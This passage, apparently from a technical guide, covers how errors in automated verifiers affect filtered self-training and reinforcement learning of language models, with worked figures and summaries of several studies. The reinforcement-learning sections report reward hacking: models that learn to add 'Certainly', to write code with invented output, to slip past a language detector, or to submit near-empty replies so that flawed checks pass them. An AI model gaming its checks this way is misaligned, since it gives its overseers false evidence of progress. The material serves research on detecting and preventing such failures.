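With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large to be chance. The judges had instructions to fail answers for unsound reasoning as well as wrong conclusions, so these figures probably include answers that reached the right number by luck and are not error rates for final answers.

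*Mining or Synthesis?* explains the trend with a proof that assumes the verifier accepts every correct answer (T = 1). Under that assumption, repeated rejections are evidence that a question is hard, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks. If T varies between questions, repeated rejections can instead mean that the verifier rejects most correct answers to that question. With p = 0.8, T = 0.1 and F = 0.05, the verifier accepts 9% of answers, but 89% of those are correct. We should therefore label some of the rejected answers too before dropping questions that needed many attempts.

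Wrong reference answers cause a similar problem. The researchers replaced 20% of the references with "0" and recorded how often the model produced an answer that matched a false reference. This happened in 4.3% of cases with two attempts and 28.1% with sixteen. If the attempts were independent, a 4.3% chance in two would become about 30% in sixteen, so extra sampling can produce more bad examples that pass even if the model gets no worse at mathematics.

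It is less clear how much these examples lower accuracy after training. The researchers trained models on pairs of accepted and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation). With the dataset fixed at 5,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 21.3% and 21.4% whether they drew 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers per question. The paper's text describes a decline at 16, but the reported scores show none. The extra false positives may have cancelled out the benefit of including harder questions, or neither may have had much effect at this scale.

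### When filtering makes little difference

Filtering can help much only if the unfiltered data contain many wrong answers. At equal dataset size, filtering multiplies the share of correct examples by precision/p. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, that factor is 3.5 at a base rate of 0.2 but only 1.1 at a base rate of 0.9. At the higher base rate, filtering also discards 18% of the data, about half of it correct.

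*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered data for training Qwen3.5-27B on computer tasks. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, produced the examples, and an AI agent wrote the tests that served as the verifier for each task. Before this training, Qwen3.5-27B scored 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark used for the comparison.

| Training tasks | Runs that passed | Score with all runs | Score with passing runs only |
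|---|---|---|---|
| One software project each | 72.3% | 56.0% (35,100 runs) | 56.4% (25,400 runs) |
| Two related projects each | 49.2% | 53.2% (7,100 runs) | 55.4% (3,500 runs) |

Filtering made almost no difference on the easier tasks and may have helped on the harder ones. The difference on the harder tasks was 2.2 points, which is uncertain because scores varied by two to three points between repeated evaluations. In both cases, training on the smaller filtered set worked at least as well and took less computation. Including the failed runs may have done so little harm because a strong model's failed run can still contain many sensible steps.

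*Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) found no significant gain from filtering the examples used to train Llama 2 7B to write database queries. The examples came from Llama 3.1 70B, which answered 77% of test questions correctly, compared with 24% for Llama 2 7B before training. Filtering didn't help whether the researchers replaced the discarded examples or let the dataset shrink. The larger model gave no correct answer to about 10% of the questions, so filtering removed those questions from the dataset.

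Adding data made a much larger difference. With 1,000 original questions and several answers to each, increasing the unfiltered dataset from 1,000 to 25,000 examples raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Increasing it further to 100,000 lowered accuracy to 63%, so repeated answers to the same questions eventually stopped helping.

Wu and colleagues also found that variety mattered more than extra answers. They doubled a dataset of about 17,600 examples in three separate ways. Adding new software environments raised the score from 53.2% to 56.0%, while adding a second question per environment raised it to 53.8% and adding a second solution per question raised it to 53.9%. If filtering removes whole questions or environments, the lost variety can therefore offset some of the gain in precision.

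The examples also have to be good enough for the model we are training. Feng and colleagues took a model that was already 93% accurate at predicting eigenvalues to within 2% and fine-tuned it on a million examples from their weaker generator. Its accuracy fell to between 76% and 87%, depending on how they chose the examples. The same data raised a model that started at 4% to as much as 78%.

### Building the dataset

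1. Label a random sample of accepted answers in each difficulty band, and record separately which have wrong conclusions and which have unsound reasoning. Estimate precision from these labels.
2. Group the wrong accepted answers by the mistake they contain. If one mistake accounts for many of them, fix the verifier or remove those answers before training, even if overall precision is high.
3. Set a maximum number of examples per question, and remove near-duplicates. Otherwise the questions that the model finds easy will dominate.
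4. If most questions already have more accepted answers than the maximum, make the verifier stricter. The rejected correct answers will cost little as long as the questions they came from keep enough examples.
5. Count the questions that have no accepted answer. Draw more samples for them at a temperature that gives varied answers, and record how many attempts each acceptance took.
6. Recheck late acceptances, and leave out any group of answers that turns out to be mostly wrong, unless they are near misses and a small training run shows that they help.
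7. Train on the filtered set and on a random unfiltered set of the same size. If the base rate is high, also train on all the unfiltered data, since the discarded examples may be worth keeping.
8. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, and compare both first-attempt accuracy and coverage on new questions. A single run can easily hide or exaggerate a difference of one or two points.

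## Repeating the round of filtering and training

Training changes the model's answers, so a second round filters a different set of mistakes. Each round removes more wrong answers if the verifier's errors are random, but if they are systematic, some wrong answers pass every time. Their share of the output can then grow each round until accuracy falls, even if the verifier's Youden's index was high at the start.

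### Three idealised cases

Suppose each new model produces answers in exactly the same proportions as the accepted answers it was trained on. If a group of answers starts with share w and each answer in it passes a check with probability a, the group's weight after n rounds is waⁿ. Dividing this by the total weight of all groups gives the group's share after n rounds.

If the verifier's errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by T/F. Starting from p = 0.2 with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, accuracy is 69% after one round, 95% after two and 99% after three. Even a poor verifier with T = 0.6 and F = 0.4 would raise accuracy from 20% to about 91% in nine rounds.

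Now suppose the verifier gives the same verdict every time it checks a given answer, as a fixed set of unit tests normally does. With the same T and F at the start, accuracy again rises to 69% after one round. But the second model writes only answers that have already passed, so T and F are both 1 on its answers, the second round removes nothing, and accuracy stays at 69%.

In the third case, the verifier has a blind spot, a kind of error that it always passes. At the start, 50% of answers are correct and pass 90% of the time, 2% are blind-spot errors, and 48% are other errors that pass 8% of the time. T is 0.9 and F is 0.117, so J is 0.78.

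| Rounds completed | Correct | Blind-spot errors | Other errors | F on this model | J | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.0% | 48.0% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 51% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 90% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.99 | −0.09 | 90% |
| 10 | 89.7% | 10.3% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.10 | 91% |
| 30 | 51.5% | 48.5% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.10 | 95% |

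The first two rounds remove nearly all the ordinary errors, so almost all the remaining wrong answers are blind-spot errors. F on the model's own answers therefore rises from 0.12 to 0.99, although the verifier hasn't changed. Once F exceeds T, each round removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, and accuracy falls. We can correctly predict from the initial J of 0.78 that the first round will help, but we can't use it to predict the effect of the fourth.

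A smaller blind spot delays the fall in accuracy but doesn't prevent it. The ratio of blind-spot errors to correct answers grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per round, so starting with 0.2% blind-spot errors instead of 2% postpones the point at which they outnumber correct answers by only 22 rounds. False negatives do little damage in a single round, but they determine how fast accuracy falls over repeated rounds. With T = 0.6, accuracy peaks at 89% after two rounds, and blind-spot errors are in the majority after seven. With T = 1, accuracy would level off at 96%.

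### What repeated selection converges to

The third case is an example of a general result. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) studies a model that trains repeatedly on its own selected outputs. In each round, a user picks one of K outputs, favouring those with a higher reward r. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to eʳ. This is the same calculation as above, with eʳ in place of the acceptance probability.

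They prove that the model converges to the outputs with the highest possible reward, in the same proportions as the first model produced them. All other outputs disappear, including good ones with slightly lower rewards. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves similar convergence for selection by a mixture of curators. If the reward is the verifier's probability of accepting an output, wrong answers that it always accepts displace correct answers that it accepts 90% of the time.

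Adding trusted data in every round can prevent this. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a fixed share of reference data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the reference distribution. In the blind-spot example, suppose a share m of each round's training data consists of answers known to be correct. Once the other errors are gone, a blind-spot share of b becomes

(1 − m)b / (0.9 + 0.1b)

after the next round. This shrinks to zero if m is at least 10%, which is 1 − T here. With m = 5%, blind-spot errors still grow to half of the output. The calculation assumes that the trusted answers cover the same questions and that the model reproduces the mixture exactly, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

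### A verifier with slightly wrong beliefs

A verifier can also be wrong without having a distinct blind spot. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in linear regression, where the aim is to estimate the true coefficient vector θ*. The first model estimates θ* from a limited set of real examples. It then generates new examples, and the next model trains only on those the verifier accepts.

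The verifier judges examples by its own coefficients, θc, which may differ from θ*. It accepts an example with input x and output y if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc,

where r sets how strict it is and σc allows for noise. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias.

The first model's coefficients are partly wrong because it was trained on few, noisy real examples. One round of filtering removes some of the generated examples that reflect this noise. This lowers the variance of the next estimate but also pulls it towards θc. With an unbiased verifier and many accepted examples, one round multiplies the squared error in each direction by a factor m² that is less than 1. If m is 0.7, the squared error roughly halves. With a biased verifier, the round helps only if the fall in variance outweighs the added bias.

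Over many rounds, the bias determines the result. Yi and colleagues prove that the model's coefficients converge to θc if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The strictness r affects how fast the coefficients converge but not the value they converge to.

Repeated rounds with the same verifier can improve a weak model but harm a strong one. Suppose a coefficient's true value is 1, the verifier's value is 1.1, and each round halves the model's distance from 1.1. A model that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.9, then 1.0, then 1.05, and approaches 1.1. Its error falls from 0.3 to zero in two rounds and then rises toward 0.1, which is still better than at the start. A model that starts at 0.95 also approaches 1.1, so its error grows from 0.05 toward 0.1.

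Even with an unbiased verifier, several rounds are needed, because a single round leaves some of the first model's error however many examples that model generates. A second round has no effect in the fixed-verdict case, but it helps here because the regression model generalises from the accepted examples and generates new ones that the verifier hasn't yet filtered.

Yi and colleagues also tested repeated filtering on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, they kept only the 10% of its images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. The best score on FID, a measure of distance from real images, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With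 weaker verifiers, quality levelled off earlier or declined, and retraining without a filter made the images much worse.

The plateau in that experiment may have causes besides the verifier's bias. The generator started from only 500 images, which limited the variety it could produce, and the verifier tended to reject the kinds of digit that were harder to generate.

In a third experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries for 15 rounds. The filter kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written reference summaries. Scores on new articles rose and then stabilised, while training without the filter brought no clear gain. But the scores used the same word-overlap measure as the filter, so they couldn't show whether the summaries were getting worse in other ways.

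### Monitoring a model through its own verifier

In the blind-spot table, the verifier accepts 90% of answers at the peak and 95% when nearly half of them are wrong. Anyone tracking only the acceptance rate would think the model was still improving.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured a similar problem in a cascade, where a cheap model answers first and a verifier decides whether to replace its answer with a stronger model's. They also trained the cheap model on the stronger model's corrections. They ran this loop on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B as the cheap model and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. They had the correct answers but withheld them from the verifier.

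The verifier's estimate of the error rate among delivered answers was about 3% in every round, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Without training, the true rate stayed near 13%, so training made the system worse while the verifier's estimate barely changed. This was a single training run, and another might give different error rates, but the gap between 3% and at least 14% is much too large to be noise.

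The experiment trained on corrections of rejected answers rather than on accepted answers, so it doesn't directly test filtered self-training. It does show why the verifier can't be used to measure the errors it accepts, since its own estimate counts them as correct. The loop also can't directly remove these errors, because only rejected answers are corrected. At the start, accepted errors make up a share (1 − p)F of all answers. Rajput and colleagues argue that the system's error will tend to settle at or somewhat below this level, depending on how much the corrections also reduce errors the verifier misses.

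In a simulated classification task where training improved the model, the share of delivered answers that were wrong started at 33%. After eight rounds, it had fallen to 25% when the model trained only on corrections, 30% when it trained on both corrections and accepted answers, and zero with a perfect verifier. Training on accepted answers therefore preserved more errors, but it didn't make them grow as in the blind-spot table. The simulated model learned enough from the corrections to fix some errors that the verifier had missed.

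Two remedies reduced the simulation's 25% error. One used four verifiers that miss different kinds of errors and discarded any answer that at least one of them rejected, which lowered the error to 14%. The other checked a random 40% of answers against the truth and trained on the results. It lowered the error only to 22%, because the verifier had already classified most of the checked answers correctly.

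The verifier's errors can also get worse when the model writes its own questions. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited R-Zero, a reinforcement learning loop in which one model generates mathematics problems and another is trained to solve them. In samples of 200 questions per round, the valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The loop keeps questions on which the solver's answers agree moderately, and only 27.6% of those kept in the fifth round were valid. By the odds formula, this filter accepted invalid questions at about 1.7 times the rate of valid ones.

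The solver's average score on seven benchmarks peaked after three rounds, and after ten it was 11.6 points below the untrained model's. To test whether invalid questions contributed to the decline, Li and colleagues trained on a set of 1,273 questions with and without repairing the 507 invalid ones. Repairing them raised the final score from 46.5 to 49.9. Repetition was another problem, since three types of question made up 60% of a sample from the fifth round.

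Errors don't always accumulate, however. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of a model's own labels rose steadily over three rounds, even as training moved to harder questions.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Checking only final answers lets through faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, which is a problem if the aim is to teach a model to reason. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested the effect over five rounds. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem and trained on those that passed a filter.

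The stricter filter required a correct final answer and also checked the working. It recomputed the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people. In the first round, it accepted 52% of all solutions, while the answer check alone accepted 78%. About a third of the solutions with correct answers therefore failed the checks on their working.

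The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, whose problems were not part of the training data.

| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 46.8% | 46.0% | 44.2% | 42.8% | 41.4% |
| Correct final answer | 45.5% | 46.4% | 47.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| Most common answer | 45.5% | 48.6% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| Correct answer and checked reasoning | 45.5% | 47.2% | 48.6% | 49.8% | 50.6% | 51.2% |

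Accuracy peaked in the second round and then fell slightly with the answer check, but it was still rising in the fifth round with the reasoning checks. The pattern was similar on new GSM8K problems, where accuracy peaked at 86.6% and ended at 85.8% with the answer check, and reached 91.0% with the reasoning checks.

The one-point drop on MATH-500 is weak evidence by itself, since repeated evaluations of the same model can differ by one or two points. The five-point gap between the two filters in the last round is stronger evidence. More data can't explain it, because the stricter filter started with a third fewer examples.

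It is less certain that removing faulty reasoning caused the whole gain. Filtering for the most common answer to each problem used no reference answers and kept about as many solutions as the answer check, yet training on those solutions led to MATH-500 scores about two points higher in every round. Something other than the number of wrong answers must have affected the scores.

The reasoning filter also makes systematic errors. A solution passes the arithmetic check automatically if the program can't read any of its arithmetic, and it can also pass with up to a fifth of its readable calculations wrong. By the fifth round, solutions from the model trained with this filter contained 5.8 readable calculations on average, compared with 4.4 for the answer-only model. The model may therefore have learned, in part, to write its working in a form that the filter could check. This could be useful,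 but a rising pass rate on the same checks can't prove that the reasoning improved.

### Plateaus that verifier errors don't explain

Gains can shrink even when the verifier is practically perfect. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) had Qwen3-4B write small programs that transform text, such as names and dates, given a few examples of inputs and outputs. Running a program on the examples shows whether it produces the required text. The model saw only some of the examples, and Strozzi trained it only on programs that also worked on the rest, which made false acceptances very unlikely.

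Across four independent training runs, the first round raised the share of easy tasks solved within eight attempts by 7.2 points on average, and the second by 1.9. On harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. The second round added less than the first in every run, so a plateau alone isn't evidence that the verifier is making mistakes.

Training mainly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach with enough attempts. The table shows coverage in one of the runs.

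| Model | Easy tasks, 8 attempts | Easy tasks, 64 attempts | Hard tasks, 8 attempts | Hard tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the original with eight attempts, but with 64 it did worse in all four runs. Song and colleagues had found that coverage didn't fall when they filtered with true answers, so training on samples filtered by an accurate verifier may or may not reduce coverage. If we plan to draw many samples and have a good verifier to choose among them, another round of training could make the final system worse.

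Running out of new questions can also cause a plateau. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a geospatial reasoning model's test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% between the first and sixth rounds, but the last round added only half a percentage point. Accuracy rose further when the researchers added training questions, so they attributed the plateau mainly to the fixed set of questions.

Changing the feedback can restart progress too. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) took a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning and trained it to revise its answers using a verifier's written comments. Its first-attempt accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while more of the original training added nothing. But most of the gain remained when the model commented on its own answers, so the gain did not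 come mainly from a more accurate verifier.

### Predicting when gains will run out

If the gains follow a regular curve, the first few rounds can show how many more are worthwhile. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models the gains with two quantities. Uₛ is the language model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, measured by how low a probability it assigns them. Uᵥ is its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best from several samples. The difference, G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, is related to the generation-verification gap of Song and colleagues, but it measures uncertainty instead of accuracy.

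The model assumes that this gap drives improvement in both quantities:

dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b) and dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b),

where t counts training epochs and α, β, k and b are constants, with α greater than β. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks exponentially, at the rate k(α − β), towards b/k. The uncertainty of ordinary answers levels off at the same rate, and a larger gap at the start leads to a larger total improvement.

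To find how long training should last, let δ be the distance between the initial gap and its limit. The gap comes within ε of the limit after

ln(δ/ε) / (k(α − β))

epochs. If δ is 0.4 and the fitted rate is 0.25 per epoch, the gap comes within 0.02 of its limit after about 12 epochs. In tests with Phi-4-mini on two sets of mathematics problems, exponential curves fitted ten epochs of measurements well, explaining over 90% of the variation.

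The equations describe the observed curves but aren't derived from how neural networks learn. They also assume that both quantities keep improving, so they can't predict a reversal. In the blind-spot example, a model that gives the same wrong answer more and more often would become more certain as it became less accurate. We can use the curve to estimate when further training will stop being worthwhile, but not to decide whether it is safe to continue.

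### Comparing a gain with measured noise

Stopping at the right round requires telling small real changes from noise. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds of self-training on Qwen3-8B and evaluated an untrained copy the same way. The untrained copy was tested twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem at temperature zero. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, and most of these changes came from the way the server grouped requests. When the test used 128 answers per problem and required a clear change in the success rate, one problem counted as lost and none as gained.

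Results also vary between training runs. With three random seeds, training on answers that matched the model's majority vote changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, so someone who ran only one seed could have decided either to continue or to stop. Filtering by the true answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed.

Average accuracy can also hide losses, even when the filter uses the true answers. In one such run, accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but 106 of 1,163 problems went from solved to unsolved, compared with a median of eight for an untrained model. This isn't a typical rate of forgetting, because Xu and colleagues had chosen problems near the limit of the model's ability, where such changes are easiest to see.

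Training on a stronger teacher's answers may help when self-training stops helping on hard problems. Their comparison included 22 competition problems that the original model almost never solved. Training on the teacher's answers clearly improved results on 8 to 11 of them per run, while self-training improved results on at most two.

### When to stop

The best early warning is a rise in F on the current model's answers. In the blind-spot example, accuracy after the second round is 94.6% and still rising slightly, so it gives no sign of trouble. If we label 400 of that model's answers, about 22 will be wrong, and the verifier will accept about 19 of those. This puts F at 0.86, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.97, compared with 0.12 at the start. Since T is 0.9, we can't expect another round of the same filtering to help.

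1. Before the first round, evaluate the untrained model several times on held-out questions to measure the noise.
2. After each round, re-estimate T and F on the new model's answers. Stop using the current filter if the data no longer show that T is greater than F.
3. Audit a sample of the accepted answers and compare the mistakes with those from earlier rounds. If one is becoming more common, fix the verifier before training again, even if average accuracy is still rising.
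4. Continue only if the gain on the held-out questions is larger than the noise between evaluations and between at least three training seeds. Count the problems lost as well as the average gain.
5. If gains stop while F is still far below T, look for another cause before replacing the verifier. Try new questions first, then a stronger teacher for problems that the model almost never solves.
6. Measure coverage at the number of samples you plan to draw in use. If it has fallen, an earlier model may be the better choice.
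7. Save the model from every round, so that you can go back to the best one when accuracy falls.

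## Reinforcement learning with a verifier that errs

Reinforcement learning also trains on rejected answers, so the verifier errors that matter most differ from those in filtered self-training. If the errors are random, training should improve the model whenever J is positive, even if most accepted answers are wrong. If the errors are systematic, the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts, even if J is high at the start.

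### Why the signal is proportional to J

GRPO takes each answer's reward of 1 or 0, subtracts the mean reward of its group of G answers, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*. Its sign determines whether the training step raises or lowers the answer's probability, and its size determines by how much.

A correct answer earns an average reward of T, and a wrong one earns F. In a large group, the mean reward is the acceptance rate, s = pT + (1 − p)F. Subtracting it gives

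correct answers: T − s = (1 − p)J

wrong answers: F − s = −pJ.

The difference between the two is J. With p = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, correct answers score 0.64 above the mean and wrong ones 0.16 below it. A verifier with T = 0.8 and F = 0 gives the same two numbers, because adding 0.1 to both rates raises the mean by 0.1 as well. (In a small group, each answer also counts towards its own mean, which multiplies both numbers by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight.)

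As filters, these two verifiers differ greatly, with precisions of 69% and 100%. They are much closer in reinforcement learning because the first verifier rejects 90% of wrong answers, and each rejection trains the model away from similar answers. This argument holds only if the verifier would usually reject the same wrong answer if it checked it again.

Dividing by the standard deviation, σ = √(s(1 − s)), changes the difference from J to J/σ. The sign stays the same, but two verifiers with equal J can now lead to different training speeds.

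### When random errors only slow training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this result to describe how accuracy on one question changes during training. If w = 1 − p is the share of wrong answers, then in the simplest version of their model

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. One factor of w(1 − w) is there because a group teaches most when it mixes correct and wrong answers. The other is there because a probability close to 0 or 1 moves little when training adjusts the model.

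Everything that multiplies J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether w shrinks or grows. If J is positive, w shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%. If J is zero, w doesn't change systematically, and if J is negative, w grows and wrong answers come to dominate. A lower positive J slows training but leads to the same end point. Questions that the model never solves are an exception, because the model produces no correct answers to reinforce.

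Final accuracy does depend on J if we add a KL penalty, a common term that discourages the model from moving away from its original answers. Accuracy then settles where the penalty balances the reward signal, so a smaller J, which weakens that signal, lowers the final accuracy.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems without a KL penalty. They ran each program on its tests and then changed some of the results at random, drawing new errors for every program. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 steps, with eight programs per group. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on 594 new problems. The untrained model scored 12.8%.

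| J | Wrong programs accepted (F) | Correct programs rejected (1 − T) | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the sign of J. The collapse at J = −0.1 was surprisingly severe for such a small value. Programs that ran past the length limit automatically got no reward, which would lower J further and may partly explain the collapse. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually reach 20.8%, so only the theory supports the claim of a shared end point.

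At J = 0.3, false negatives did less damage than false positives. Rad and colleagues say their predicted rates for late training support this result, but the rates contradict it. According to those rates, errors should disappear faster when the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but training with that verifier gave the worse result.

The σ in the equation explains the gap better. If every question had a base rate of 12.8%, the verifier with only false negatives would accept 4% of programs, giving σ = 0.19, and the one with only false positives would accept 74%, giving σ = 0.44. The first verifier's signal would therefore be about 2.3 times as strong. In groups of eight, this advantage shrinks to about 1.25 times, because 73% of the first verifier's groups contain no accepted program and so provide no training signal. Under the equation, the false-negative verifier has the advantage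 only when the base rate is below 50%, and the false-positive verifier has it above that, so the result doesn't establish a general rule that false negatives are safer.

### Why fixed verdicts bring back the precision ceiling

Dorner and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider a model that maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model. They prove that as β approaches zero, the best model gives the same answers as rejection sampling, in the same proportions. Its accuracy therefore equals the precision ceiling, which is below 100% whenever F is above zero.

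The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the verifier's errors. The best model under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is that answer's average reward, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If the verifier's errors are redrawn on every check, as Rad and colleagues assume, R is T for every correct answer and F for every wrong one. The odds of a correct answer then grow by a factor of e^(J/β), which has no upper limit. If each answer has a fixed verdict, as Dorner and colleagues assume, R is 1 for every accepted answer, whether correct or wrong, and 0 for every rejected one.

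The table applies both assumptions to the usual example, with p = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Accuracy, errors redrawn | Accuracy, fixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 69% |

With a strong penalty, random and fixed errors are hard to tell apart. As the penalty weakens, random errors average out over many checks while fixed ones remain. Unit tests and answer-matching rules nearly always give the same program or answer the same verdict, so the right-hand column usually describes them better. A language-model judge that samples its verdict falls in between. If the judge has a blind spot, wrong answers can eventually dominate, as they did with repeated filtering.

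Many training runs use no KL penalty. If the verifier's verdict on each answer is fixed, any mixture of accepted answers then earns the maximum reward, and which mixture the model reaches depends on the course of training. The equations of Rad and colleagues predict that among equally rewarded answers, the one most common at the start comes to dominate. Accuracy on the question could therefore rise to 100% if that answer is right, or fall to zero, well below the ceiling, if it is wrong.

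Their equation still gives the direction at any one moment if we use the current T and F, but training can change both.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how much the kind of verifier error matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer exactly, and built specific mistakes into the verifier. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps per run, with four answers per question and new questions at every step.

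The table shows first-attempt accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Verifier's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
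| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. If the training budget runs out before a model catches up, it ends with a lower score.

Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic. Models can't always avoid false negatives, however. If a verifier rejected every answer on one topic, a model would have nothing to learn from on that topic.

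Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted answers within a tolerance of the true value, F rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer in each group then got the same reward, so accuracy plateaued. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, the model put it in front of its ordinary working, and accuracy plateaued for the same reason.

With "python", accuracy collapsed because when the model used the word, it habitually wrote code it had no way to run and then made up the output. The verifier rewarded this every time, so the model unlearned the arithmetic it could already do.

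To see which features cause a collapse, the researchers trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Before training, they measured how often the phrase appeared and its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing it would have under an error-free verifier. A positive value means the phrase tends to appear in correct answers. The table shows four of the runs.

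| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the first run, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even when rare, because they became more common as the model learned to answer correctly. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared before the false rewards could reinforce them, so they did no harm.

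The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the researchers halved the tolerance by accepting only estimates that were too high, or only those that were too low, F was lower at the start but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided error apparently taught the model to over- or underestimate. The effect of an error also depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it, but most of the tolerances made its accuracy collapse.

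A verifier error does less harm when it occurs only some of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, though learning was much slower. At 50%, the model didn't learn to give these answers, and training was almost normal.

The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training methods and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task was simple arithmetic with planted errors, so the study shows that these patterns can occur, not how often they occur with ordinary verifiers.

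Real judges can have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems. Most of the judge's false positives were nearly empty replies. The model had converged on submitting such replies within about 170 steps.

### Why studies disagree about noise

Some studies conclude that reinforcement learning tolerates a lot of verifier error, while others conclude that even a little does harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed verdicts at random while training on MBPP. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, reversed the rewards on randomly chosen mathematics questions. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. Zhang,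 whose audit of MBPP programs appeared earlier, compared training on the original and extended tests.

| Study | Error | Result compared with cleaner training |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | All verdicts reversed in 20% of groups | Within 1 point |
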